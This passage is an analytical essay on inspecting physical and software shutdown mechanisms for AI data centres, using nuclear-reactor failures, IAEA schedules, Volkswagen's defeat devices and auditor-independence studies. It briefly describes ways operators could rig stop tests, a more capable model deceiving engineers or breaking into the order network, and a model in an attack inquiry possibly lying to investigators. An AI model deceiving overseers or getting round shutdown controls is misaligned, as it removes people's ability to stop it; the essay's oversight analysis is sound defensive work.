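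| Interval between tests | Share of faults the test can find | Out of order, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | All | 2.5% |
| 3 months | 95% | 4.9% |
| 1 month | 80% | 10.7% |
| 3 months | 80% | 12% |

A government with money to spare should therefore improve the test before adding visits. Switching from quarterly to monthly visits triples their number but gains little more than one percentage point, while improving the test and keeping visits quarterly gains seven.

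Browns Ferry 3, a nuclear reactor in Alabama, had the kind of fault that a piecemeal test could easily miss. On 28 June 1980, during a routine shutdown, its operators began a scram, the rapid insertion of control rods that shuts a reactor down. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Bulletin 80-17* (1980) reports that 76 of the 185 rods did not go fully in. All 76 were on the east side of the core, and every rod on the west side went in properly (Lanik, 1981). The operators twice drained some water from the system and tried again, but 47 rods were still partly out. The fourth scram inserted them, about 15 minutes after the first.

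In a reactor of this type, water pressure drives the rods in, and the water they displace flows into a holding space. The space on the east side was apparently already partly full, so the displaced water had nowhere to go. Three weeks later, the NRC's *IE Bulletin No. 80-17, Supplement No. 1* (1980) said the water had almost certainly been there but could not fully explain how it got there. The best estimate was a blocked vent or drain.

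One rod displaces little water, so a test of rods one at a time might well have succeeded even if the space for that water was nearly full. Testing a data centre's shutdown one block at a time has the same weakness. The breakers may all draw the current that opens them from one battery, and a weak battery could open a single breaker every quarter for years but fail to open 19 at once.

### Two breakers with the same neglected part

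The reactor at Salem 1, in New Jersey, had two breakers in series, and opening either one would shut it down. On 22 February 1983 the protection system sent both breakers an automatic signal to open, but neither did, so the operators shut the reactor down by hand. The plant's computer data showed that the breakers had failed, but the staff didn't notice and restarted the reactor, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*. On 25 February the breakers failed again. Only this second failure led anyone to notice the first, according to the NRC's evaluation of whether the plant could restart. The NRC fined the owners $850,000, its largest fine until then.

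The NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failures to excessive wear from improper maintenance, while the owners blamed a lack of lubrication. Either way, both breakers contained the same neglected part, so the second one added very little protection. The same could happen in a data centre whose operator buys all its breakers from one maker and has one contractor maintain them.

Salem also shows why a test has to follow the same route as a real order. The automatic signal cut the current to one coil to release a complicated latch, while the operators' manual control used a second coil with a simpler mechanism. The second coil worked on both days, but testing it every morning would not have shown whether the latch worked. Similarly, an engineer who tests an AI stop by opening a breaker by hand has tested the breaker but not the signed order, the communication line or the equipment that receives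 the order.

The rules had required a test of the automatic route every 62 days, which is more often than quarterly, and the breakers still failed together. Houston (1983), in *Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1*, calculated what the interval should have been. Houston, an NRC official, started from a target that the shutdown system be unavailable no more than 3 parts in 100,000 of the time:

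| Assumption | Evidence for the failure rate | Interval needed |
|---|---|---|
| The two breakers fail as one system | One failure in 250 reactor-years | 6 days |
| They fail independently | 21 breaker failures in 220 reactor-years | 35 days |
| They fail independently | Data from Westinghouse, which designed this type of plant | 2.5 years |

The first row uses λT/2 and the others use λ²T²/3. The longest interval is about 150 times the shortest, though all three are for the same pair of breakers. Houston called the calculations preliminary, warned that the models might be grossly oversimplified, and supported testing every 30 days. The NRC had 250 reactor-years of experience to debate, but no such record is available to anyone who proposes three months for an AI stop or has to decide what California's recommended periodic tests should mean in practice.

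Testing can also be too frequent. Salem's owners proposed to test the manual route every seven days, and Houston thought this might do more harm than good. Technicians might forget to return the system to normal afterwards. During a test, the breakers still in service also received signals from only one set of control circuits, so one fault there could have prevented an automatic shutdown.

The formula needs only one more term to show the effect. Suppose that each test takes the stop out of service for eight hours while technicians connect instruments and put everything back. If d is that time in years, the total share out of order is

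λT/2 + d/T

With λ at 0.2, this comes to 5 per cent for weekly tests, 1.9 per cent for monthly tests and 2.9 per cent for quarterly ones. The best interval is √(2d/λ), or about 35 days. If inspectors could test without disabling anything, the second term would disappear and only cost would limit how often they tested.

### Violations timed to the calendar

An operator can time a violation around inspections, whereas a breaker fails regardless of the schedule. If inspectors come on a fixed date each quarter, an operator who begins a violation as soon as they leave has about 90 days before they return. The 19,000 chips in the first section's example finish a training run in 90 days. The operator could also bypass the breakers the day after each visit and reconnect them the day before the next. Inspectors might never catch this unless the operator broke a seal or left some other trace.

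Random visits remove the safe period. If visits average four a year and one is equally likely on any day, whatever has happened before, the chance of at least one visit within t days is

1 − e^(−4t/365)

Random inspections have a 28 per cent chance of catching a violation within 30 days and a 63 per cent chance within 90. On the fixed schedule, a well-timed violation has no chance of being caught in either period.

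However, random visits take longer on average to catch accidental faults. Random gaps are uneven, and a fault is more likely to begin in a long gap than a short one, so the average wait between a fault and the next visit is 91 days instead of 45. The breaker from the earlier example would be out of order about 5 per cent of the time, twice as much as with the same number of regular tests. There is about a one-in-seven chance that no inspector will come for six months.

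| Schedule | Well-timed violation caught within 30 days | Caught within 90 days | Longest gap | Out of order through accidental faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four fixed visits a year | 0% | 0% | 91 days | 2.5% |
| Four random visits a year, on average | 28% | 63% | No limit | 5% |
| Four fixed and four short random visits | 28% | 63% | 91 days | 2.5% |
| Twelve random visits a year, on average | 63% | 95% | No limit | 1.7% |

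The third schedule seems the best use of inspectors' time. They would run the electrical tests only on the fixed visits, because those tests need preparation. On the random visits, they would just examine seals and count a sample of chips. By the last section's figures, a full visit takes about 30 inspector-days and a count of 300 chips takes about six. Four random counts a year would therefore add 24 inspector-days to the 120 needed for the four fixed visits, an increase of a fifth.

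These percentages are high estimates because they assume that inspectors arrive without warning and recognise every violation in progress. If inspectors miss half of those violations, the 28 per cent falls to 15. If a foreign inspector needs a visa, an escort or even an hour at the security desk, the operator has time to reconnect a breaker. An extra training run is harder to conceal in an hour, though the operator could stop it and claim that the chips had been doing something else.

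None of these schedules can be relied on to interrupt a fast violation. If an operator had 100,000 chips instead of 19,000, the same training run would take about 17 days, and four random visits a year would have only a 17 per cent chance of interrupting it. Inspectors would need to make about 28 random visits a year to have a 90 per cent chance of arriving within 30 days of the start of a violation. Copying the finished weights could take 13 minutes, so a visiting inspector would have almost no chance of interrupting it.

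Quarterly visits are good at catching slow violations. Suppose an operator removes ten chips from the building each quarter but leaves them on the inventory. If inspectors look for 300 chips chosen at random from the inventory, they have about a 15 per cent chance of finding that at least one is missing at the first visit. The number missing grows to 20, 30 and then 40 at later visits, and with a new random sample each time, the chance of discovering a missing chip during the year is about 79 per cent. The operator could avoid detection by reporting the missing chips as broken, so inspectors would want to see the broken chips.

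The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material around the world, expects cheats to try to hide missing material during its visits. One method it lists is borrowing material from another facility until the inspection ends. A company with several data centres could do the same with chips, which are easier to move than plutonium. Signed chip identities would make this difficult, and visiting several of the company's sites on the same day would make it harder still.

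### Why nuclear inspectors chose one month, three months and a year

In the 2001 edition of its safeguards glossary, the IAEA set target times for detecting the diversion of different materials and used them to decide how often to inspect. It based the targets on estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb. In the table, highly enriched uranium means uranium with at least 20 per cent uranium-235, and irradiated fuel means fuel that has been in a reactor.

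| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Target for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is not in irradiated fuel | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium of lower enrichment, and thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The agency assumes that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, including the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. This is sensibly pessimistic, because a government planning to cheat would probably prepare first. Even so, the detection targets are not strict. A state that diverted plutonium metal could finish making the weapon's plutonium parts within ten days, almost three weeks before the one-month target for detecting the diversion.

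So there is a respectable precedent for a quarterly interval, but it belongs to a material that takes one to three months to convert. The equivalent for an AI stop is the time between disabling the stop and reaching whatever it was there to prevent. By the IAEA's reasoning, this is what three months would suit:

| Violation | Time needed | Would a quarterly visit suit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the trillion-weight model on 19,000 chips | 90 days | Just about |
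| Training it on 100,000 chips | 17 days | No |
| Copying the finished weights to another site | 13 minutes | No, and nor would a daily one |

The interval should therefore depend on the size of the site. To interrupt a forbidden training run, inspectors need to visit a building with twice as many chips about twice as often. As chips improve, a building of the same size can finish a run sooner, so an interval that fits when a treaty is signed will gradually become too long. The 90-day run licence described earlier has the same problem.

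The 2001 targets applied to states where the agency had not been able to rule out undeclared material and activities. Longer intervals were acceptable where it had ruled them out. This makes sense because material taken from a declared site is less useful to a state with no secret plant to convert it. Similarly, inspectors might reasonably visit a country less often if it had accounted for nearly all of its AI chips.

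The IAEA has since moved further from a common timetable. Its 2022 glossary repeats the estimated conversion times but describes a plan for each state that sets how often to inspect based on the state's nuclear industry, its cooperation and the agency's experience there. Some plans include random inspections at short notice, where conditions allow. AI inspectors could start with a common quarterly schedule, which is easy to explain and hard to criticise as favouritism, and adjust it once they know the sites. But rival governments may object when the adjustments differ, since each will suspect that the other has easier terms.

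### When the model or the building has changed

A test can also go out of date even when nobody has made a mistake or cheated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and a typical lead has lasted about seven weeks, according to Epoch's analysis as reported in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

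At that pace, a model that was the most capable in the world on the day of an inspection would probably lose that position before the next one. But the figure describes competition between companies, so the lead can change even if nothing changes at the data centre the inspectors visited. Some changes may also be noise. Epoch scores GPT-5.4 at 156.2 and GPT-5.5, released seven weeks later, at 158.6, but the uncertainty around each score is about ten points wide.

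A single company's release dates are better evidence here. In Epoch's table, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, followed by Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, and then Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The average gap was seven weeks. An inspector who visited Anthropic's servers every quarter would find, on average, nearly two new top models released since the last visit. Each would have been running inside the company for some time before its release.

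How much of the old test survives depends on what has changed:

| Change since the last visit | What the old test still supports | What needs a new test |
|---|---|---|
| A new model on the same servers | Breakers, wiring and inventory | The company's software controls, and whether the permitted shutdown time is still short enough |
| A new block of servers | The stops on the old blocks | The new block's breakers, power paths and inventory |
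| A new generator or battery | The inventory and the order line | The shutdown of every block that the new source could supply |
| A new duty officer or signing key | All the equipment on site | Whether an order gets through |

A breaker that cut the power to GPT-5.4 will also cut the power to GPT-5.5, because it responds to a signal regardless of what the chips are computing. This is another reason to prefer a physical stop to one that depends on the model's cooperation or on software around the model, which would need new evidence for each version.

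A more capable model can still undermine a physical stop indirectly. It may be better at deceiving the engineers who would open the breakers, or at finding a way into the network that carries the order. It may also do serious damage sooner, in which case the permitted shutdown time may be too long even if every breaker passes its test. The Epoch AI index has risen by about 14 points a year at the frontier since September 2024, or 3.5 points a quarter, but nobody knows how to convert index points into minutes of warning. Someone therefore has to review the permitted time when the model changes, a job more for people who evaluate models than for electrical inspectors.

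Changes to the building are less frequent but undermine the last test's results more. Suppose that a week after a visit, an operator adds a block of 1,000 chips. The block will run for 12 weeks before an inspector sees it. If it is wired incorrectly, an order to shut down the building will leave its chips running, even though no breaker has failed and nobody has cheated.

### Checks triggered by a change

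The obvious remedy is to require a check whenever something important changes, as well as every quarter. Nuclear regulators do this routinely. The IAEA requires a state to submit new design information whenever it plans to change a facility in a way that matters for safeguards, and inspectors can then confirm that the building matches the description. After the failures at Salem, the owners promised to have the manufacturer test each repaired coil mechanism 25 times on a test breaker. They would then test the reactor's own breakers at least ten more times, measuring each one's response time, before returning them to service.

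The best time to test a shutdown is before new equipment starts work, when it disrupts almost nothing. Shutting down a block already in use may delay a training run. A simple rule would be that no new block, power source or breaker may enter service until inspectors have watched it being switched off. The operator would lose money if the inspectors were late, so the government would need to promise a visit within a few days.

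New models would trigger checks more often. A company releasing one every seven weeks would need about seven checks a year, compared with four scheduled visits. If each check required a full visit of 30 inspector-days to a single site, the checks would take about 220 inspector-days a year there, compared with 120 for the quarterly visits. That would be wasteful, since a new model doesn't alter the wiring. A drill of the company's software controls, held once per model instead of once per site, would cover most of what had changed. If each drill took three days and the company had to pass it before releasing the model, seven drills would delay releases by a total of about three weeks a year.

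The rule would also have to define what counts as a new model. Companies revise their models without changing the name, and a modest amount of extra training can add a dangerous ability. Requiring a drill for every revision would give inspectors more drills than they could handle, but if the rule covered only models with new names, companies would keep the old name to avoid drills. A threshold based on the computation used for extra training would be measurable, though it would miss changes that come from better tools around the model.

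A failure at one site can also be a reason to check others. Five days after the scram failed at Browns Ferry, the NRC ordered every operating reactor of the same general type to look for trapped water within three days. Within 20 days, each also had to carry out one manual and one automatic scram, with more than half of the rods withdrawn, and compare the results. After Salem, the NRC sent *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983) to all operating reactors and plants under construction. It covered both the trip systems and general management. For AI, if a breaker jams at a site in Virginia, every site with the same model of breaker should test its own. Such tests are among the few defences against a shared defect, which redundancy can't deal with and a quarterly schedule might take three months to reveal.

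Quarterly visits would still be necessary because triggered checks depend on the operator to report the trigger. An operator who considers a change minor, or does not want to delay a launch, can choose not to report it. On a scheduled visit, inspectors can compare the building with the last declared plan and find undeclared changes, such as an added generator.

### Watching all the time

Continuous monitoring reduces the interval almost to zero for whatever the instruments can detect. Browns Ferry after 1980 is a small example. The NRC first told reactor owners to check the holding space for water every day, and allowed weekly checks if the first six days went well. It then reported that Browns Ferry had installed instruments to monitor the water level continuously. This was much better than repeating the scram more often, because the instruments could detect the condition that made a scram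 fail before anyone needed to use one.

A data centre could have similar instruments. A small current through the coil that opens a breaker would show that the coil and its wires were intact. An automatic message every minute would show that the order line was working, and a sensor could report the voltage of the battery that powers the breakers. None of these would detect a seized breaker. The fault at Salem was a badly lubricated mechanism, which a reading of the coil's current would probably have missed.

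The value of monitoring for accidental faults therefore depends on which faults it detects. In the earlier case, the quarterly test misses 20 per cent of faults and the stop is out of order 12 per cent of the time. If the monitors detect only faults that the quarterly test would find anyway, they can't reduce the time out of order below 10 per cent. If they instead detect half the faults the test misses, it falls to 7 per cent, even if they detect nothing else.

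Monitoring has a clearer advantage against deliberate violations. A camera or an electronic seal can report an opened cabinet within seconds, so it could catch an operator who bypasses the breakers between visits, which is the violation that a fixed schedule is worst at catching. Monitoring what the chips compute would be far more ambitious. Harack and colleagues think it would take purpose-built verification hardware in the data centres and a mutually trusted data centre of the kind described earlier. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor beside each AI chip that could save snapshots of the chip's memory or limit which other chips it exchanges data with. An enclosure might destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. The example building would need 19,000 of them, and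 its owner would want to be very sure that a technician's accident never triggered an enclosure.

False alarms are a less visible problem. Suppose that each of the 950 blocks at the 50 largest sites has one monitor, which takes a reading every hour and gives a false alarm once in a thousand readings. Together, the monitors would give about 8,300 false alarms a year, or 23 a day. Somebody has to investigate each one, and after a few months of finding nothing, that person will be tempted to assume the next one is false too. Less sensitive monitors would give fewer false alarms but miss more violations. The IAEA faces the same choice when it accounts for nuclear material, and it usually sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent or less to limit how many discrepancies it must investigate.

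Operators may also resist a permanent outside connection more than quarterly visits. A monitor that reports to a foreign government could reveal when a company starts a large training run, and intruders might use the connection to break into the data centre's network. Instruments that can only send data, over a line separate from that network, would reduce the risk of intrusion. To reveal less about training runs, inspectors could store detailed readings under seal on site, transmit only an hourly signal that no reading had crossed a limit, and read the full record at their next visit.

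The monitors would need testing as well, because a camera can freeze and a meter can keep reporting yesterday's value. These failures are also hidden, so λT/2 applies to them. On the quarterly visit, an inspector could open a sealed cabinet without warning the monitoring centre and time how long someone takes to call. At Salem, the computer recorded the first breaker failure correctly, but the reactor was running again before anyone understood the record.

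## Whether a passed inspection can be believed

The value of a passed inspection depends on how likely a defective stop would be to pass too. If nearly every defective stop would pass, readers learn almost nothing from the inspectors' report, however carefully the inspectors worked.

### How much one pass is worth

Suppose that, before the test, there is a 10 per cent chance that a stop is defective. The test finds 80 per cent of defects and never fails a sound stop. Out of 1,000 such stops, the 900 sound ones pass, and so do 20 of the 100 defective ones. The chance that a stop which passed is defective is therefore 20 out of 920, or 2.2 per cent. In general, if p is the chance of a defect beforehand and d is the share of defects that the test finds,

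chance of a defect after a pass = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

If 100 of 1,000 stops are defective and the operator can prepare so well that the test finds only 20 per cent of the defects, 80 defective stops pass along with the 900 working ones. The chance that a stop that passed is defective is then 80 out of 980, or 8.2 per cent. The inspectors would write the same report whether or not the operator had prepared.

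| Evidence | Chance that the stop is defective |
|---|---|
| No test | 10% |
| One pass, test finds 80% of defects | 2.2% |
| One pass, operator prepared, test finds 20% | 8.2% |
| Four passes, each with a fresh 80% chance of finding the defect | 0.02% |
| Four passes, all blind to the same 20% of defects | 2.2% |

Four passes are much better than one only if each test has a fresh chance of finding the defect. Inspectors who always shut down one block of servers at a time will never find a battery that is too weak to open all the breakers together. Real tests probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose the test can never find 15 of every 100 defects but finds about 94 per cent of the others, which again makes 80 per cent overall. After four passes, the chance of a defect is still 1.6 per cent, not much better than after one. Even if each test did have a fresh chance, quarterly passes could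 not reduce the doubt to 0.02 per cent, because new faults appear between visits.

Nobody knows what share of defects a shutdown test would find, but inspectors could estimate it by having a colleague secretly plant harmless faults. If they found 16 out of 20, the best estimate would be 80 per cent, though with so few trials the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 per cent. The operator would need a second way to stop the affected servers while a fault was in place. The estimate would be a poor guide to kinds of failure that nobody had imagined, because somebody has to think of a fault before planting it.

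### Tests that an operator can stage

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that turned the full emission controls on only during an official test, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The software recognised a test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, says these inputs "precisely track" the federal test procedure.

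*EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015), a briefing for Congress, explains that two kinds of routine checks had missed Volkswagen's excess emissions. Manufacturers had to test cars after production, and the EPA ran its own tests on a few dozen vehicles a year, some chosen at random. University researchers found the excess by measuring emissions on the road. A BMW diesel met its targets in the same study, so the standard was achievable.

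Changing the test conditions exposed the fraud. Choosing more cars at random would not have, because the software was in every affected car and recognised the test procedure. In the formula, d was close to zero, so years of passes should have left the EPA about as doubtful as at the start.

A breaker cannot distinguish a test from an emergency, but software that relays the stop order to it could. A test order would probably name one block and arrive while inspectors were in the building, whereas an emergency order might name all 19 blocks of the example data centre at three in the morning. An operator could therefore program the software to relay test orders and drop emergency ones. The operator could also rig a test without any software, by posting its best engineers beside the breakers on inspection days.

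The usual remedy is for inspectors to choose the time and the equipment at random. Given the Volkswagen case, they should also vary the conditions, for example by sending the order at night, using the deputy's signing key, or stopping several blocks together while the servers are fully loaded. The program in the example would still pass these tests, because it fails only when an order covers the whole building.

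Full shutdowns are costly, so inspectors would order few of them, and operators would know it. If inspectors picked one site in 50 each year, an operator who had rigged its site would have a 2 per cent chance a year of facing a full shutdown. Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements for cheating on emissions tests. A 2 per cent chance of losing the same $4.3 billion is an expected loss of about $86 million, which a company close to finishing a very valuable model might accept. Prison sentences or the loss of the right to operate might deter it better.

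A company can also pass off deliberate cheating as a mistake. Volkswagen first blamed a software problem and said a voluntary recall would fix it. The AI Kill Switch Act's 30-day allowance for correcting technical defects would make this excuse more useful, because officials would have to prove the company had known about the defect all along. Past penalties don't seem to have ended cheating in the car industry. Yacobucci lists cases going back to 1973, when the EPA accused Volkswagen of installing defeat devices.

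### Auditors who want to be invited back

Inspectors may also find a defect and fail to report it. Suppose a test finds 80 per cent of defects but the inspector reports only half of those. Only 40 per cent of defects are then reported, so a pass leaves a 6.3 per cent chance of a defect instead of 2.2 per cent.

In October 2026 Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told the California Senate that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that they can keep working with them (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the state Assembly, has heard the same from evaluators, the article reports, and asks what they avoid saying to keep their contracts. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the arrangement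 to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted.

METR's inquiry into the July attack on Hugging Face depended on OpenAI in another way. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the inquiry used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The investigators used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read more than 70,000 messages between the agents, and a version of that model had taken part in the attack. They said they could not rule out that the model had lied to them. Their findings may be right, but an outsider has little means of checking.

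METR has acknowledged such limits before. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that nobody should consider its early work on GPT-4 and Claude an audit. METR worked under confidentiality agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found.

The best evidence that different rules can change auditors' behaviour comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on pollution audits there. Under the existing system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. The researchers randomly selected half of 473 plants for a new system. It assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central pool,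 and an independent agency rechecked a sample of the readings. Auditors in the new system reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited then cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several rules at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Still, it supports California's recommendation that the state consider assigning auditors to AI companies. Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. The recommendations would also require auditors to hold a licence, which the state could revoke if they lost their independence or lacked expertise.

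California law already sets some rules on auditors' independence. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that two statutes signed in September bar auditors from checking their own earlier work or having interests likely to impair their objectivity. Auditors also can't assign anyone to an audit who, in the past 12 months, was responsible at the company for what is being audited. But the statutes don't require any company to be audited. The November recommendations would, and the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the testing would cover every stage from training to deployment.

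These remedies depend on having enough qualified auditors. A state with only two or three will hesitate to revoke a licence, and assigning them at random achieves little if all of them hope to work for the same few companies later. People move easily between scrutinising AI companies and working for them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's AI law, notes that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers OpenAI. This shows how hard it is to keep the two groups apart, though it isn't evidence that the report is biased. Having the state assign auditors also doesn't remove the state's own interests, since a governor who has promoted a shutdown law may not want to hear that the shutdowns don't work.

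Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose longer-term safeguards, including cooling-off periods for people moving between auditors and AI companies and a body that audits the auditors. They also define four levels of assurance. Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and current practice reaches the lowest at best.

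Those levels describe audits of a whole company's safety and security, which involve much more judgement than a shutdown test. A block of servers either stopped within the permitted time or didn't, so an auditor who wanted to please the company would have to falsify a reading instead of toning down the wording. Soft pressure could still affect which blocks the auditor tests, how much notice the company gets, and whether the auditor reports a slow breaker as a defect or an observation.

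### Instruments that both sides can trust

A false meter reading can mislead even an honest inspector. In arms control, inspectors fear that an instrument supplied by the host country has been rigged to give a reassuring result, while the host fears that one brought by the inspectors also collects secrets. At a data centre, a power meter supplied by the operator might read zero whenever the operator wished, while one from a rival state might record enough detail to reveal when a company is training a new model.

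Letting both sides examine the inspectors' meter does not fully settle whether it can be trusted, because both want it after the inspection. The host wants to examine it before it enters the building and keep it afterwards in case it has stored something, while the inspectors want to take it home to check that the host did not alter it during the examination.

The two sides can instead build the instruments together and divide them by lot. Suppose they make 30 identical meters from a design that both have studied. Each side takes ten, chosen at random, to dismantle, and the remaining ten go into the building and stay there. If the host had secretly altered ten of the 30, the chance that the inspectors' ten would include none of them is

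C(20, 10) / C(30, 10) ≈ 0.6%

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k meters out of n. If the host had altered only one, the inspectors would miss it two times out of three, but it would have only a one-in-three chance of being installed in the building. The same draw protects the host against a hidden transmitter.

To protect secrets further, the designers can make the meter show only whether the block's power is below an agreed limit. This suits a shutdown test because the inspectors do not need to know what the servers were doing beforehand. However, they are also less likely to notice if something is wrong with a meter that shows so little.

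Random selection works only if the experts who dismantle a meter can recognise an alteration. They may miss a back door inside a component that both sides bought from the same supplier. The meters in the building also need seals and cameras to protect them after installation. Simple instruments make all of this easier. An expert can check a thermometer far more thoroughly than they can check a computer, and both sides can put their own thermometers in the same cooling pipe. If the two readings agree, they can be false only if both thermometers are wrong in the same way.

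The problem is much harder for inspectors who want to know what chips are computing, because they need complex equipment close to the operator's secrets. Harack and colleagues write that the openness needed to prove compliance may make a state less secure, and they call this trade-off the central political challenge for some AI agreements. They recommend combining imperfect tools so that each covers another's weaknesses. For a shutdown test, that could mean measuring power and heat with instruments from different makers.

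### The same inspection in three settings

Suppose inspectors visit the example data centre, find all 300 sampled chips in place, and watch each of the 19 blocks stop. A regulator checking a domestic company, a government checking an ally and a government checking a rival should draw different conclusions from this, because they began with different suspicions.

In every setting in the table, the chance of an accidental defect is 8 per cent, and the test finds 80 per cent of such defects. It finds only 20 per cent of deliberate ones, because whoever creates a defect on purpose will also try to hide it. The chances of a deliberate defect are invented for illustration.

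| Who is checking | Deliberate defect, before the test | Any defect, before the test | Any defect, after a pass | If the test fails, chance that the defect is deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator checking a domestic company | 2% | 10% | 3.4% | 6% |
| A government checking an ally | 5% | 13% | 6% | 14% |
| A government checking a rival | 30% | 38% | 29% | 48% |

The pass removes about two-thirds of the regulator's doubt but less than a quarter of the rival's. If better methods raised the share of deliberate defects found from 20 to 60 per cent, the rival's remaining doubt would fall from 29 to 18 per cent, but the regulator's only from 3.4 to 2.6 per cent. Defences against deception are therefore much more useful between rivals, and a regulator may do better to spend its money on finding accidental faults.

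A domestic regulator could reasonably conclude that it can stop training at this building. It can also punish a company that lied and receive reports from the company's employees. Singer and colleagues describe California's current approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and public bodies check their claims. Scher suggests that companies could periodically submit statements, signed by five or more employees in different divisions, that no forbidden research is under way. A similar statement that nobody had bypassed the stop would make a conspiracy harder, since more people would have to lie.

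An ally could draw much the same conclusion about the equipment but should be less sure that anyone would use it. The company's own government might be reluctant to shut down a national champion, and testing the breakers can't show whether it would. Allies may also go easy on each other, because a failed inspection would embarrass a friend and invite a stricter inspection in return. A shared body could reduce this temptation. The European Union's scientific panel on AI is a partial precedent, though it does not conduct shutdown tests. It has 60 experts, with no more than three from any one country, according to TNW. When the panel issues an alert about a dangerous model, the European Commission gains investigative powers.

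A rival should conclude from a passed inspection only that these chips were in this building and stopped on this day. The other government may have undeclared sites or copies of the model elsewhere, so the inspection doesn't establish that it can or will stop its AI programme. Visiting 50 declared sites would not provide 50 independent pieces of evidence, since a government that rigged one might well rig them all the same way. Rivals therefore also gather evidence without the host's cooperation, for example by satellite. Scher notes that arms-control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START explicitly allowed such monitoring and forbade interference with it.

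Even the rival's narrow conclusion can be useful. Two governments might each be willing to limit their AI work if the other did, but refuse because neither can tell whether the other has. Harack and colleagues argue that verification can make agreements possible in such a deadlock.

The last column of the table shows why a treaty should plan for failed tests. When a breaker jams, the regulator should assume poor maintenance, but a rival has almost as much reason to suspect sabotage. If the treaty let the operator repair the breaker under supervision and repeat the test before anyone made a formal accusation, a mechanical fault would be less likely to cause a diplomatic crisis.

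### Whether regular checks create false security

Critics could accept all these remedies and still argue that regular checks do more harm than good. A certificate encourages people to believe the problem is under control, so governments allow more dangerous models and companies spend less on other precautions. Adam Thierer's warning in Reason about a "false baseline of safety" applies to inspections as well as to the switch.

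Jefferson Public Radio reports that Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology expects organisations to do the minimum when they commission AI assessments only to satisfy a legal requirement. Bauer-Kahan worries instead that companies will test for show unless strong legal requirements prevent it. Both may be right. A law can make companies hold tests without making them want to find faults, so a useful law would make the minimum demanding. If an operator can't predict which blocks inspectors will stop, or under what conditions, the easiest way to pass may be to keep the whole system working.

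The reply to the critics is that an untested veto has the same faults, undetected. Both breakers at the Salem reactor failed even though the rules required regular tests, but without tests the operator would have had even less chance of finding and repairing the neglected part. Perez argues that failure in tightly coupled systems such as agentic AI should be treated as normal. On that view, a government that has never seen its veto fail has probably not tested it hard enough.

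A rough calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose again that ten out of 100 stops are defective. If a test finds eight and the operators repair them, two defective stops remain, and the public would be worse off only if checking made people so careless that emergencies became more than five times as common. If operators prepare for the test and it finds only two, eight defective stops remain, and a rise in emergencies of more than 25 per cent would leave the public worse off.

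Critics of a predictable, easily staged test therefore have a good case, because even a little complacency would cancel its benefit. Their case against a demanding test is weaker, because inspections would have to make people several times more reckless to cancel the benefit. That seems unlikely, though nobody has measured it for AI. People may also trust a switch that has never been tested, although critics tend to assume they wouldn't. For example, the public could easily take the AI Kill Switch Act's untested shutdown requirement as proof that companies can shut their models down.

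Inspectors can limit false security by stating the limits of a pass. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. Inspectors could replace a certificate that a data centre is "safe" with a report that all 19 blocks stopped within four minutes when tested one at a time, that they did not test a simultaneous shutdown, and that the result lapses if the operator adds a power source. Publishing the number of failed tests across all sites would also help. If the inspectors of 50 data centres reported no failures for several years, the public should ask whether they were able to detect failures.
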